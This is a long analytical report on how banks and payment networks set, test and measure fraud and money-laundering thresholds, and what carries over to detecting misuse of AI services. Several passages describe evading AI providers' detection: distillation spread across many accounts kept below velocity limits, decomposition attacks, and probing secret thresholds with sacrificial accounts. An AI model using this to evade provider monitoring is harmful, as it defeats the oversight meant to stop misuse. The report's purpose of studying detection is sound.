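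The bank's decisions still imply a value for M. If each review costs €50, the extra student alerts cost €20,000 a month and produce about 12 reports, or roughly €1,700 per report. The café alerts that the bank gave up cost €15,000 and produced one report. By paying for the student alerts but not the café alerts, the bank has acted as though a report is worth between about €1,700 and €15,000. Managers might not be comfortable writing that range down, but calculating it would at least show them whether they were applying the same standard to both segments.

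Deloitte warns that a wish to keep costs down may also bias how analysts judge the extra alerts, since each suspicious case they find is a reason to hire more analysts. One precaution would be to mix below-the-line cases with normal alerts so that analysts can't tell which are part of the test.

### When rules overlap

A bank runs many rules at once, and several may target the same crime, so Deloitte recommends adjusting them together. Suppose the hypothetical bank also has a rule for transfers abroad, and it already flags nine of the 12 students that the lower cash threshold would catch. Lowering the threshold would then add only three new cases, at a cost of nearly €6,700 each, and the bank might decide against it.

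The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a cash rule and a transfer rule both flag the same launderer. An above-the-line test of the cash rule suggests that the bank can safely raise the cash threshold, because the transfer rule would still catch this customer. A separate test of the transfer rule suggests that the bank can raise that threshold too, because the cash rule would still catch the customer. If the bank raises both thresholds, neither rule catches the launderer. To avoid this, the bank has to test the proposed rules together on the same customers.

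### Running a rule silently

Before enforcing a rule, a company can test it on past or live transactions, recording whom it would have flagged without acting on the result. Oracle's *Generating Experiments for Segment* explains how a bank can copy recommended thresholds into an experiment, look at the results and try a different recommendation if they are disappointing.

Testing a new rule on past data is quick, but the old rules have already shaped that data. If a merchant used to block customers after seven card attempts, it can't tell from its records whether those customers would have succeeded on the eighth or made 500 more. For a rule looser than the old one, a silent run on live traffic avoids this problem only if the company also stops enforcing the old rule for some customers. Both tests measure the burden on honest customers better than they predict what criminals will do, because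 criminals have not yet had to respond to the new rule.

Cloudflare's documentation describes a similar approach for protecting APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software uses another's. Its abuse-detection tool groups requests by session and by endpoint, the address for a single function such as logging in or searching. This works like customer segmentation, since a normal rate of searches would be suspicious for logins. The tool shows the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of the request rate and recommends a limit. Customers whose plan allows it can first log the requests that exceed the limit and check who sent them before blocking any.

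Suppose that 99% of sessions on a login endpoint make fewer than eight requests in ten minutes. On a site with a million sessions a day, a limit of eight could still affect 10,000 of them. The site might find from its log, though not from a percentile chart alone, that most of these come from one office whose employees share a session through a badly written tool. It could then fix or exempt the tool instead of raising the limit for everyone.

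### Documentation and validation

Banks must be able to explain how they chose their thresholds. Deloitte says German banks need audit-proof records of how they derived each rule and threshold, and that outside reviewers may treat missing records as a failure to meet the law, which can lead to fines. German banks usually review the whole system once a year, and also when their policies or risk appetite change. Regulators' need to understand how the system works has also slowed the use of machine learning to set thresholds.

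American supervisors have recently relaxed their approach to model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

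The guidance divides validation into three parts. Reviewers first examine whether the model's design makes sense, including its assumptions and choice of data. They then compare its output with actual outcomes. After that, the bank keeps monitoring performance as its products, customers and markets change. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, they should take extra care, for example by limiting how they use the model. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force a change.

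It is unclear how much of this applies to a velocity rule. The agencies' definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A merchant's rule of seven cards in 15 minutes, chosen by common sense, would seem to fall outside it. A threshold that a bank derives from percentiles and sampling may fall inside because it has some statistical theory behind it, even if the finished rule looks just as simple. Either way, below-the-line testing is a form of the outcomes analysis that the agencies describe, and a bank that skips it has little evidence that its threshold is right.

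### What carries over to AI requests

An AI company could use much of this procedure. It could divide its accounts into consumer chat users, ordinary developers and customers that run thousands of coding agents. It could study the request rate in each group, set a threshold at a high percentile and log the results before blocking anyone. Analysts could then review accounts on both sides of the threshold. For adversarial distillation, the number of requests is at least a rough measure of the attacker's progress.

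Even there, a collector with many accounts can stay below the line. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's disclosure averaged under 700 exchanges each. Spread over 30 days, that would be about 22 a day, which could easily be below the median for developers, let alone the 95th percentile. Below-the-line testing might still help if the sample included accounts far enough below the line and the analysts recognised similar prompts across accounts.

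Requiring fresh authentication when a running total reaches a limit could help against stolen credentials, because someone who has stolen an API key may not be able to pass a check that its owner can. But much legitimate traffic comes from software running unattended, so the provider would have to ask a person at the customer's company to approve further use. An attacker who opened the account would also pass the check easily, since it establishes who is using the account but not why.

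A more fundamental problem is that requests to an AI model have no agreed unit of harm comparable to a payment's amount. A bank can add up three €50 payments and ask for a PIN when the total exceeds what it is willing to lose. Three requests for ordinary code functions may together produce most of a harmful program or nothing harmful. Token counts are a poor measure of danger because a short answer may supply the one piece an attacker lacks, while a long answer, such as a summary of a novel, may be harmless.

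The lack of a unit also undermines the tests. A bank analyst who finds a suspicious cash deposit can ask the café for its sales records, but an analyst who reads four requests from a decomposition attack may find nothing to ask about. Even an honest programmer would often struggle to prove what a short function was for. Cardholders also notice and report many fraudulent payments, which helps banks see some of what their rules missed, but no one receives a statement listing the harmless-looking answers used in an attack.

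Glukhov and colleagues' measure of leakage comes closest to a unit of harm, since it is based on how much a set of answers improves an attacker's chance of answering a dangerous question. They could calculate it because they had chosen the question and knew the correct answer. But an AI company watching live traffic would first have to guess which question the user was trying to answer.

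## How are false positives measured when most alerts are never confirmed?

Suppose an AI service has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. A rule catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That gives 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the rule's precision is about 8%. Analysts who review the alerts will clear about 11 honest customers for every attacker they find.

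If b is the base rate, r the share of malicious accounts that the rule catches (its recall) and f the false positive rate, the precision is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When malicious accounts are rare, precision depends mostly on the ratio of b to f. The table shows the precision of a rule that catches 90% of malicious accounts.

| Malicious accounts per million | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
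|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 90% | 99% |

Catching more attackers barely improves precision. If the rule in the first example caught all 100 attackers, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting its false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise its precision to 47%.

Nobody knows the base rate for misuse of AI models. Lee assumes that between 0.01% and 5% of transactions on an AI service are malicious. Over that range, the same rule applied to transactions would have a precision of anywhere from 8% to 98%.

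The effect of a false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per account or per request. A rate of 0.1% per account affects one honest customer in 1,000. At 0.1% per request, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests in a month has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are random, which they probably aren't. A security researcher may trigger the same rule every week while most customers never do, and an average rate doesn't show this.

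### What "95% false positives" means in banking

*Swedish Financial Sector Struggles To Harness AI Amid Skills Shortage* (2025), a press release from the consultancy Advisense, reports that 85–95% of alerts in banks' monitoring are false. Figures like this are common in banking. They are shares of alerts, so they describe low precision, but they are easy to misread as false positive rates.

Suppose a bank screens 10 million transactions and gets 1,000 alerts, 950 of them false. The alerts have a precision of 5%, but fewer than one in 10,000 honest transactions triggered one. If the false positive rate were 95%, the bank would have flagged about 9.5 million transactions.

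Precision determines how much of the analysts' work is wasted, and the false positive rate determines how many honest customers the rule affects. A bank can tolerate a precision of 5% when an alert only prompts an analyst to review an account. If the same rule closed accounts automatically, 19 out of 20 closures would affect honest customers.

### From alerts to reports

Banks can't observe precision directly, because they rarely learn whether a customer was laundering money. Instead, they use the alert conversion rate, which is the share of alerts that end in a report to the authorities (in the United States, a suspicious activity report, or SAR).

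In the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large American banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts and filing over 640,000 SARs in the previous year, a conversion rate of roughly 4%. The ratio is approximate because one report can cover several alerts and some reports start with a tip from staff. The banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this and related compliance work. If all of that money had gone to reviewing alerts, each alert would have cost about $150.

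The survey is old, and the institute represents large banks that want lighter reporting rules. Newer figures are scarce and no more encouraging. EY (2018) surveyed banks in Europe and the Middle East and found that conversion rates had not improved since 2014. FF News reports a software vendor's study that puts the rate at 2% for rule-based monitoring. The Swedish figure implies 5–15% if banks count every report as a true alarm. Consultancies and vendors sell replacements for the systems they criticise, so they have reason to pick unflattering numbers, but the banks' own figure falls in the same range.

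A higher conversion rate doesn't necessarily mean a better rule. If a bank turns 40 of its 1,000 alerts into reports, and nervous managers then tell analysts to report anything doubtful, the number might rise to 80 without the bank finding any more crime. Court (2026) argued that American rules encourage this in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testimony to Congress for the Bank Policy Institute. Banks face penalties for failing to file reports, and they must file one if they cannot identify a lawful purpose for an unusual transaction. An alert can become a report just because the analyst couldn't explain the transaction.

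Over-reporting is expensive. In a survey of 15 large banks, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimated that each SAR takes 21.41 hours of work.

### Whether investigators use the reports

In the 2018 survey, banks that kept records said a median of 4% of their SARs led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Multiplying this by the share of alerts that became SARs suggests that about 16 alerts in 10,000 led to an inquiry. The true share of useful alerts is probably higher, because investigators can search the government's database of reports without contacting the bank.

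European figures are also low, though they measure different things. According to the study in FF News, the Dutch authorities received 3.48 million reports in 2024 and judged fewer than 3.5% of them suspicious, while France's agency found about 5% of reports actionable. In Germany, police investigated 15% of reports, and 95% of the cases forwarded to them ended without prosecution.

The most detailed evidence on use comes from the US Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), which examined the reports that institutions must file when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Institutions must file them even when they suspect nothing, so the reports show what a threshold produces on its own. Institutions filed about 167 million of them in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed 5.4% through the main government portal.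 If the threshold, set in 1972, had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in each year since 2014.

Access is a poor measure of usefulness. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the main details on a search page without leaving a record of access. In 2023, agencies accessed 52% of the reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all reports. Investigators usually search by name, so a report with more names comes up more often. Some officials told GAO that these long reports are hard to interpret and often produce false matches.

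GAO surveyed the 327 agencies with direct access, and 60% replied. From the replies, it estimated that 91% considered the cash reports important to investigations or prosecutions. But an estimated 90% could have used SARs instead, and only 13% tracked their use of the cash reports.

Tax investigators have better records. FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that collects the reports, says in its *Year in Review for FY 2025* that 11.7% of the criminal investigations the tax service opened began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires both kinds of report. In 88.6% of all the investigations opened, the main suspect had at least one filing on record. The higher figure includes suspects whom investigators had already identified by other means, and some of the filings may concern only a large cash deposit.

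In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) treats only the lower figure as evidence that the reports reveal crimes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Anthony estimates that about 275 tax investigations began with one of the year's 28.7 million reports. That estimate seems to include only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report (SAR), and including the other filings would raise it to about 308. Both totals leave out the FBI, which made 5,957 arrests tied to such reports, though FinCEN does not say how many of those cases began with a report.

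Anthony's distinction is good, but a report that helps an existing investigation is still useful. The bigger difficulty in measuring false positives is that 11.7% and 88.6% are shares of investigations, while precision would be a share of reports. Few agencies record enough to calculate precision.

### Honest payments that banks refuse

In card payments, the most harmful false positive is the false decline, when a bank or merchant refuses an honest customer's payment. Some customers reveal the mistake by passing an extra identity check and trying again. If 300 of 1,000 refused payments go through this way, probably at least 30% of the refusals were false. The other 700 customers may have been thieves, or honest customers who paid with another card or gave up.

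The result also depends on whether the bank counts payments or money. Suppose a rule blocks 99 fraudulent payments of €10 and one honest payment of €2,000. Its precision is 99% by number and 33% by value.

### Why the labels are poor

To calculate precision, a company needs to label each case as honest or criminal. For card fraud, the label is usually a chargeback, a payment that the bank reverses after the cardholder disputes it. Cardholders may take weeks or months to notice a fraudulent payment, so a company that tests a rule on last month's payments will count some of the fraud it caught as false positives. Some chargebacks are also wrong, because people dispute payments they made themselves and forgot or regretted.

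Labels for money laundering are worse. A suspicious activity report (SAR) records a suspicion, and the Bank Policy Institute stresses that it is not a legal judgment that a crime took place. Deloitte compares the problem to sorting horses from donkeys when many of the animals are mules, and no definitive test exists for a suspicious transaction. A bank normally knows only about the transactions it reported itself, and very few countries make sure that banks share this information.

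Banks seldom hear what happens to their reports, either. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports, so FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback. According to Court, the examiners who judge banks' monitoring are not allowed to know how the reports are used.

Records of cleared alerts may also be missing. The credit union regulator NCUA (2025) says American institutions don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This saves work on innocent customers, but a bank that stops keeping notes loses its evidence of which alerts were false and why.

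Deloitte proposes training a model on analysts' past decisions, including how long they spent on each alert, to suppress alerts they would dismiss. The bank would have plenty of examples, since analysts dismiss most alerts. But the model would also copy their mistakes. If analysts have always dismissed alerts about a certain kind of laundering, the model will learn to suppress those alerts, and the measured precision will go up.

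A blocked payment can't produce a chargeback, whether the customer was honest or not, so chargebacks can't show whether the block was correct. When a rule blocks nearly all fraud of one kind, the records of completed payments contain hardly any of it, and a later analyst might conclude that the rule is no longer needed. An AI company that refuses a request likewise never finds out what the user would have done with the answer.

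### Samples, exceptions and appeals

One remedy is to investigate a random sample of cases that the rule did not flag, which extends the below-the-line testing that banks already do near their thresholds. In the opening example, ten malicious accounts remain among the roughly 999,000 that the rule did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including at least one of them. Analysts would need to review about 259,000 accounts for a 95% chance, which would take over 43,000 hours at ten minutes each.

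The company can review fewer accounts by sampling more heavily where it expects to find attackers. If a risk score placed five of the ten attackers in a group of 5,000 accounts, reviewing about 2,250 from that group would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one. The company would still need to sample the remaining accounts, because the score may be wrong.

A company can learn about blocked cases by letting a small random sample of them through. Suppose a rule flags 100,000 payments a month and the bank approves 1% of these anyway. If 80 of the 1,000 approved payments turn out to be fraudulent, the rule's precision is about 8%, with a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, and it wrongly flags roughly 92,000 honest payments a month. At €50 per payment, the experiment costs the bank €4,000 in fraud. The sample must be random, since approving only the payments that look safest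 would make the rule seem worse than it is.

An AI company could probably let some flagged accounts through when it suspects distillation, because a few hundred more answers make little difference to a collector who needs millions. Letting through a request that might supply the last piece of a weapon design would be far more dangerous. The company would also have to investigate every exempted account itself, whereas a cardholder will probably complain about an exempted payment that was fraudulent.

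Appeals cost less but give a biased estimate. If a company closes 1,000 accounts, 100 owners appeal and 90 win, then at least 9% of the closures were mistakes, assuming that the company judged the appeals correctly. Attackers can win appeals with a good cover story, however. The 90% success rate can't be applied to all the closures, because attackers with several accounts may not bother to appeal and honest customers may move to a competitor instead. The company could contact a random sample of the 900 owners who didn't appeal, although those who reply won't be typical either.

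### Lee's simulated AI service

Lee knows of no public dataset of AI usage that marks which users were malicious. AI companies have good reasons not to release one, since it would reveal how much misuse got through and help attackers learn which behavior gets them caught. Lee therefore simulated an imaginary company, Five Elements Inc., and published the results as a dataset of user sessions.

The simulation first draws a campaign, such as distillation or credential theft, and the type and skill of its operator. It then creates the accounts, about 12 on average for a distillation campaign, and generates their sessions day by day. Distillation accounts at first behave like ordinary users. When the company suspends some of them, a skilled operator shifts the work to the rest. Some honest users are heavy users who are hard to tell from distillers. They make about 25 requests per session, compared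 with 33 for distillers.

Lee's simulation gives every session three sets of labels. The true labels are available only because the sessions are simulated. The investigated labels are what careful analysts would confirm, typically 14 to 90 days later. The operational labels come from the company's own suspensions and are what a safety team would have most of the time. They include false accusations, miss some attackers and arrive late. Lee assumed that only 10% of distillation sessions would ever be identified, after a median delay of 90 days.

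Lee trained a detector on the operational labels, using a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The detector used only data that a real company might observe, such as the number and timing of requests, shared devices and the account's previous week. Lee then tested it on later sessions from accounts that were not in the training data.

The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves down a list of all sessions, ranked from most to least suspicious. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate.

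Suppose a detector ranks ten sessions and puts the only two malicious ones first and second. A common way to estimate the area under the precision-recall curve is to average the precision at each malicious session, which gives (1/1 + 2/2)/2 = 1. If the safety team missed the attacker ranked first and wrongly suspended an honest user ranked tenth, the same ranking would score (1/2 + 2/10)/2 = 0.35 under the team's labels.

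Lee's detector had a similar drop. The last two columns show its precision and recall with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Labels used for the test | Sessions marked malicious | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.22% | 0.993 | 77% | 99% |
| Investigated | 0.70% | 0.609 | 36% | 80% |
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.313 | 36% | 38% |

Of 100,000 test sessions, 3,220 were malicious, but investigators would have confirmed only 700. Measured against confirmed cases, a perfect detector that flagged exactly those 3,220 sessions would seem to have a precision of 22%. The AUPRC figures are also not quite comparable, because the base rate differs from row to row. Even an AUPRC of 0.313 is about 21 times that of a random ranking.

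The precision of 77% depends on a fairly high base rate. If only 0.01% of sessions were malicious, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 1%.

The detector also had to name the type of attack. The simplest method, picking the most probable category, nearly always chose "honest" because about 98% of sessions are honest. Lee measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The score for distillation was 0.00, even though the detector had ranked those sessions well. Lee then tried accepting "honest" only when the detector was at least 95% sure, and otherwise choosing the attack type that exceeded its own threshold by the largest ratio. This raised the score for distillation to 0.65, and the average over all nine categories from 0.295 to 0.489. No method scored above 0.042 for the misuse of AI agents.

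None of the categories was a decomposition attack. The detector relied most on an account's average number of requests over the past week, which would help little against someone who needs only four requests.

A simulation can't show how well a detector would work on real traffic. Lee decided how the attackers behave, so the detector may only be picking up patterns that Lee built in, as Lee acknowledges. Each attacker also uses only one kind of attack, which makes detection easier.

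The simulated label errors are probably also too favorable to the detector. In the simulation, a distiller who imitates an honest user well is no less likely to be identified than a clumsy one, whereas real analysts would miss the best imitators most often. A detector can average out random errors in its training labels, but it learns systematic ones, so 0.993 is likely to be far too optimistic. The drop to 0.313 depends on how much noise Lee chose to add. The experiment proves that a good detector can score badly when the labels are poor, but a safety team that measures 0.313 on its own labels still can't tell whether its detector is good.

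### What could serve as ground truth for misuse

Some misuse has a victim who can report it, such as the owner of a stolen API key, who may notice unexpected charges as a cardholder does. Distillation has no such victim among the customers, but a company may find outside evidence of it, for instance if a rival's model repeats odd phrases that the company planted in its answers.

A company can also create its own ground truth. It could hire testers to carry out known attacks from ordinary-looking accounts and count how many its rules catch. This measures recall, but only for methods the testers think of. To measure the false positive rate, the company could run the same rules on traffic it is confident is legitimate, such as that of its employees or vetted customers. Students and new developers may look more suspicious than either group, so the measured rate would probably be too low.

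These two tests still don't give the rule's precision, because the company chose how many attacks to plant. Suppose the rule catches 60% of the planted attacks and flags 0.1% of the honest accounts. If 0.01% of real accounts are malicious, its precision is about 6%. If 1% are, it is about 86%. To estimate the actual percentage, the company would have to investigate a random sample of real accounts, which is difficult.

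Decomposition attacks are the hardest to label because the requests contain so little evidence. Proof would usually have to come from elsewhere, for example if police seized a computer that held the assembled result. A company can at least disclose how many cases it couldn't settle. If it has confirmed 100 of 1,000 flagged accounts as malicious and 300 as honest, leaving 600 uncertain, the precision is between 10% and 70%.

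## How do launderers and fraudsters adapt, and how do the rules respond?

Since the 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A criminal with $90,000 can avoid a report by making ten deposits of $9,000 on different days. This practice, called structuring, closely resembles a decomposition attack, because each deposit is ordinary and only the series evades the rule. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) say in *Searching for Smurfs* that structuring had become a recognised problem by the mid-1980s. Lawmakers, banks and card networks have therefore had about 40 years to respond.

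### Making the splitting a crime

According to Lincoln Daily News, drug traffickers in Miami used small armies of "smurfs", who travelled between banks and branches making small deposits. Several federal appeals courts did not consider splitting deposits this way a crime, according to *Structuring*, an archived chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. Congress made the practice a crime in October 1986.

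The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans splitting transactions, or helping someone else split them, in order to evade the reports. Because the offence depends on purpose, a shopkeeper who splits legally earned takings to avoid the reports commits it just as a drug dealer would. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

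Purpose is hard to prove, and the Supreme Court made it harder in 1994. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, it ruled that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew both that the bank had a duty to report and that the splitting was illegal. Investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew it was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted began challenging their convictions. That September, Congress removed the requirement to prove this knowledge, and prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reports.

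From 2009 to 2014, the Justice Department brought 787 structuring cases against 1,126 defendants, according to Lincoln Daily News. That is about 130 cases a year in a country where institutions file millions of cash reports. The law may also deter people who never appear in these figures, but nobody can count them.

### Adding up a day's deposits

Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must also treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count together, so spreading cash among them doesn't lower the total. A deposit made at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day.

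FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation* gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and later that day deposits $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank is aware that the same person made both deposits, it must report $11,000. Totaling deposits separately for each account would have missed this, because neither account received more than $10,000.

The rule works like a fixed-window rate limit and has the same weakness at the boundary. Someone can deposit $9,000 late on Monday and another $9,000 early on Tuesday, a total of $18,000 within 24 hours, without triggering a report. The criminal law is much wider, and NCUA and the other agencies define structuring to include transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, even if the total never exceeds $10,000 at any single bank on any single day. The daily total catches simple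 cases automatically, but catching the rest depends on someone noticing a pattern and inferring the depositor's purpose.

### Deposits just under the line

A restaurant and a launderer that each deposit $9,500 in cash every Saturday produce the same bank records. For years, banks tended to report both. In October 2025, NCUA, FinCEN and three other American agencies clarified that a deposit at or near $10,000 is not in itself enough to require a suspicious activity report. A bank must file one only if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the cash reports. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* quotes John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, who called the time and expense of reporting structuring data on legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

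The guidance didn't change the law, and the agencies still expect banks to look for structuring. But they asked banks to rely less on the amount deposited and more on context, such as whether the restaurant's deposits match its sales.

The threshold itself may change. A bill described in ABA Banking Journal would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The bill had reached the full House by March 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026), but the threshold was still $10,000 in August. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on increases that take account of how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

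The threshold has moved the other way in one region. The Treasury can set special reporting amounts for a particular area, and the ban on structuring also covers attempts to evade those. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that some money services businesses (a category that includes cheque cashers and money transmitters) in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

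The reporting threshold determines how many deposits someone with $90,000 in cash must make to avoid a report. Three would be enough under a $30,000 threshold, and nine are enough under the present one. If every business had to report transactions of $1,000 or more, it would take at least 91. That lower threshold would make laundering much more laborious, but businesses would also have to report a great many people paying rent or buying a used car.

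### Do transactions cluster below thresholds?

If people split transactions to avoid a threshold, there should be more transactions than expected just below it and fewer just above. Economists call this bunching, and they use it to study how taxpayers respond to tax brackets.

Nershi (2024), in *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, looked for bunching, a cluster of transactions just below a threshold, in data from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges. A new rule required exchanges to check the identity of customers who converted cryptocurrency worth at least 1,000 dollars or euros into ordinary money. Nershi found significant evidence that users adjusted their transactions to stay below this amount. Some of them were probably launderers. Others may simply have disliked giving identity documents to an exchange, and the bunching can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

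*What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) found a statistically significant rise in banks' reports of structuring when many cash businesses closed in spring 2020. It suggests that criminals had been mixing their cash with the takings of such businesses, and had to split deposits once they lost that cover. This is plausible, but lockdowns also changed how honest people used cash, and the reports record only suspicions. If the explanation is right, structuring is partly a fallback for criminals who have no good cover story, and counts of it understate how much dirty cash gets through.

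### Keeping the threshold secret

The $10,000 threshold is public because it is in the law. Banks also set their own alert thresholds, which are generally lower, and keep them confidential. A launderer who doesn't know a bank's threshold must choose between very small deposits, which are safe but slow and expensive to manage, and larger ones, which are cheaper but may trigger an alert. Bank employees sometimes help criminals, and one who revealed the exact threshold would let the launderer deposit just below it.

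Jensen and colleagues developed a test for whether a threshold has leaked, and applied it at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients where Jensen worked. They sorted payments by size into a histogram, using a logarithmic scale because payments range from tiny to enormous. They then fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the histogram away from the threshold and used it to estimate how many payments there should be near the threshold if nobody were avoiding it. Their measure of splitting is

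(observed − expected just below the threshold) + (expected − observed just above it).

Suppose the curve predicts that 10% of payments fall just below the threshold and 8% just above it, but the bank finds 10.6% and 7.7%. The measure is the excess below plus the shortfall above, or 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 percentage points. The researchers recalculated the measure on 10,000 random resamples of the payments to judge whether such a result could be due to chance.

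They first tried the method on simulated payments. When they split 0.5% of the payments, the test detected the splitting in every version they ran. At 0.1%, it detected the splitting in two out of three versions on a set of 250,000 payments and in none on a set of 50,000. In the smaller set, that meant missing 49 large payments split into 106 smaller ones, which could be as many as one gang would split in a good year.

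The bank's real payments from 2019 showed no sign of splitting below either of two secret thresholds. The bank later retired one of the thresholds, which allowed another check. Payments in the last month before the change were distributed much like payments in the same period a year later. A difference as large as this would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

The result is reassuring about leaks but is weak evidence of how much laundering went on. Launderers who don't know the threshold may split their money into sums far below it, leaving no cluster. The check on the retired threshold also assumes that anyone who had learned the number would also have known it no longer applied. The smooth curve fitted some of the real payments less well than the simulated ones. For one type of payment, the measure was as low as −3.2 points, while splitting 0.5% of payments in the simulation had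 raised it to only about one point. An error of that size could hide a modest amount of splitting.

AI companies publish their rate limits because developers need to plan around them, but they can keep their velocity rules secret. An attacker can still find the threshold by experiment. Someone with many accounts can increase the activity on one of them a little each day until the company closes it, then run the others slightly below that level, having lost only one account. A company can make the experiment less informative by varying how long it waits before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which day's activity was too much, but the account keeps working in the meantime.

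### Making the threshold random

A company could also change the threshold unpredictably. Suppose a bank draws a new alert threshold for every cash deposit, with any amount between $5,000 and $10,000 equally likely. A deposit of $6,000 then has a 20% chance of triggering an alert. A launderer who needs 15 such deposits to bank $90,000 has only a

0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5%

chance of avoiding an alert altogether. The launderer can be sure of avoiding one only by keeping every deposit to $5,000, which takes 18 deposits.

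The random threshold is therefore no better for a cautious launderer than a fixed one of $5,000, but it is much better for honest customers. Someone who sells a car and deposits $6,000 would certainly trigger an alert under the fixed threshold, but has only a one in five chance of doing so under the random one. The chance of triggering at least one alert grows with repeated large deposits, which honest customers make less often, although the restaurant with its weekly takings would trigger alerts regularly.

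The bank would have to explain to its auditors why it reviewed one customer and not another who had deposited the same amount, which it could do by recording each random draw. Customers might be harder to satisfy if the rule blocked payments instead of prompting a review.

An AI company could use the same method against distillation, where each account makes hundreds of requests and would face the risk repeatedly. The method wouldn't help against a four-request decomposition attack.

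### Recruiting other people

A bank must add up a customer's deposits only if it knows they are connected, so launderers use other people. Jensen and colleagues describe networks of low-level helpers, called smurfs or money mules, who move money for someone else and may not realise they are taking part in a crime. A mule typically receives money in an ordinary bank account and passes it on.

Mules pass identity checks without forging anything because they are real people with real addresses, and they may have years of normal transactions. If ten mules deposit $9,000 each on the same day at ten different banks, the launderer has placed $90,000 without any bank receiving more than $10,000. The law treats the ten deposits as one scheme, but no bank has the information to connect them.

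Recruiting people brings expenses and risks that opening false accounts doesn't. Mules expect payment, some will keep the money, and any of them can talk to the police. These problems grow with the network and may limit its size more than the threshold does.

### Guessing spread across 400 shops

Card fraudsters can spread their attempts across merchants without recruiting anyone. *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017) examined the payment pages of 400 leading online merchants. The Newcastle University researchers found that the shops asked for different card details and ran different security checks. A thief could test a few guesses at each shop's checkout and build up the full set of details needed to pay online. iTnews' *Distributed guessing attack could reveal Visa card details* reported that this could take seconds.

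Suppose a thief needs to guess a missing detail with 1,000 possible values, and each shop allows ten attempts. The thief has a 1% chance of guessing it at one shop, but can try every value across 100 shops without exceeding any shop's limit. Each shop's velocity rule might be sensible on its own, and tightening every shop's limit to five attempts would only mean that the thief needs 200 shops.

The two largest card networks handled this differently. Mastercard checked transactions from many sites centrally and detected the guessing after fewer than ten attempts, while Visa's network allowed unlimited guesses as long as the thief spread them across sites. Visa also carried payments for many merchants, so it could have counted the attempts on each card across all of them. In the example above, a limit of ten attempts per card across all sites would have held the thief to a 1% chance.

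As with password throttling, spreading out the attempts doesn't reset a count kept on the target. The researchers also noted that the attack would be impractical if all the sites ran the same checks. But thousands of competing merchants would have to agree to that, and some would worry about losing sales, so it's easier to change one network.

Visa's enumeration rules and Europe's authentication requirements should since have made this kind of guessing harder to profit from. In Newcastle University's own account of the study (2016), Martin Emms, one of the researchers, advised cardholders to use only one card online and keep its spending limit as low as possible. This reduces the loss but does not prevent the guessing.

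### Aurora

The merchants' problem is harder for banks because no single company handles all their payments. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, has run two projects to find out how much banks would gain by combining their data.

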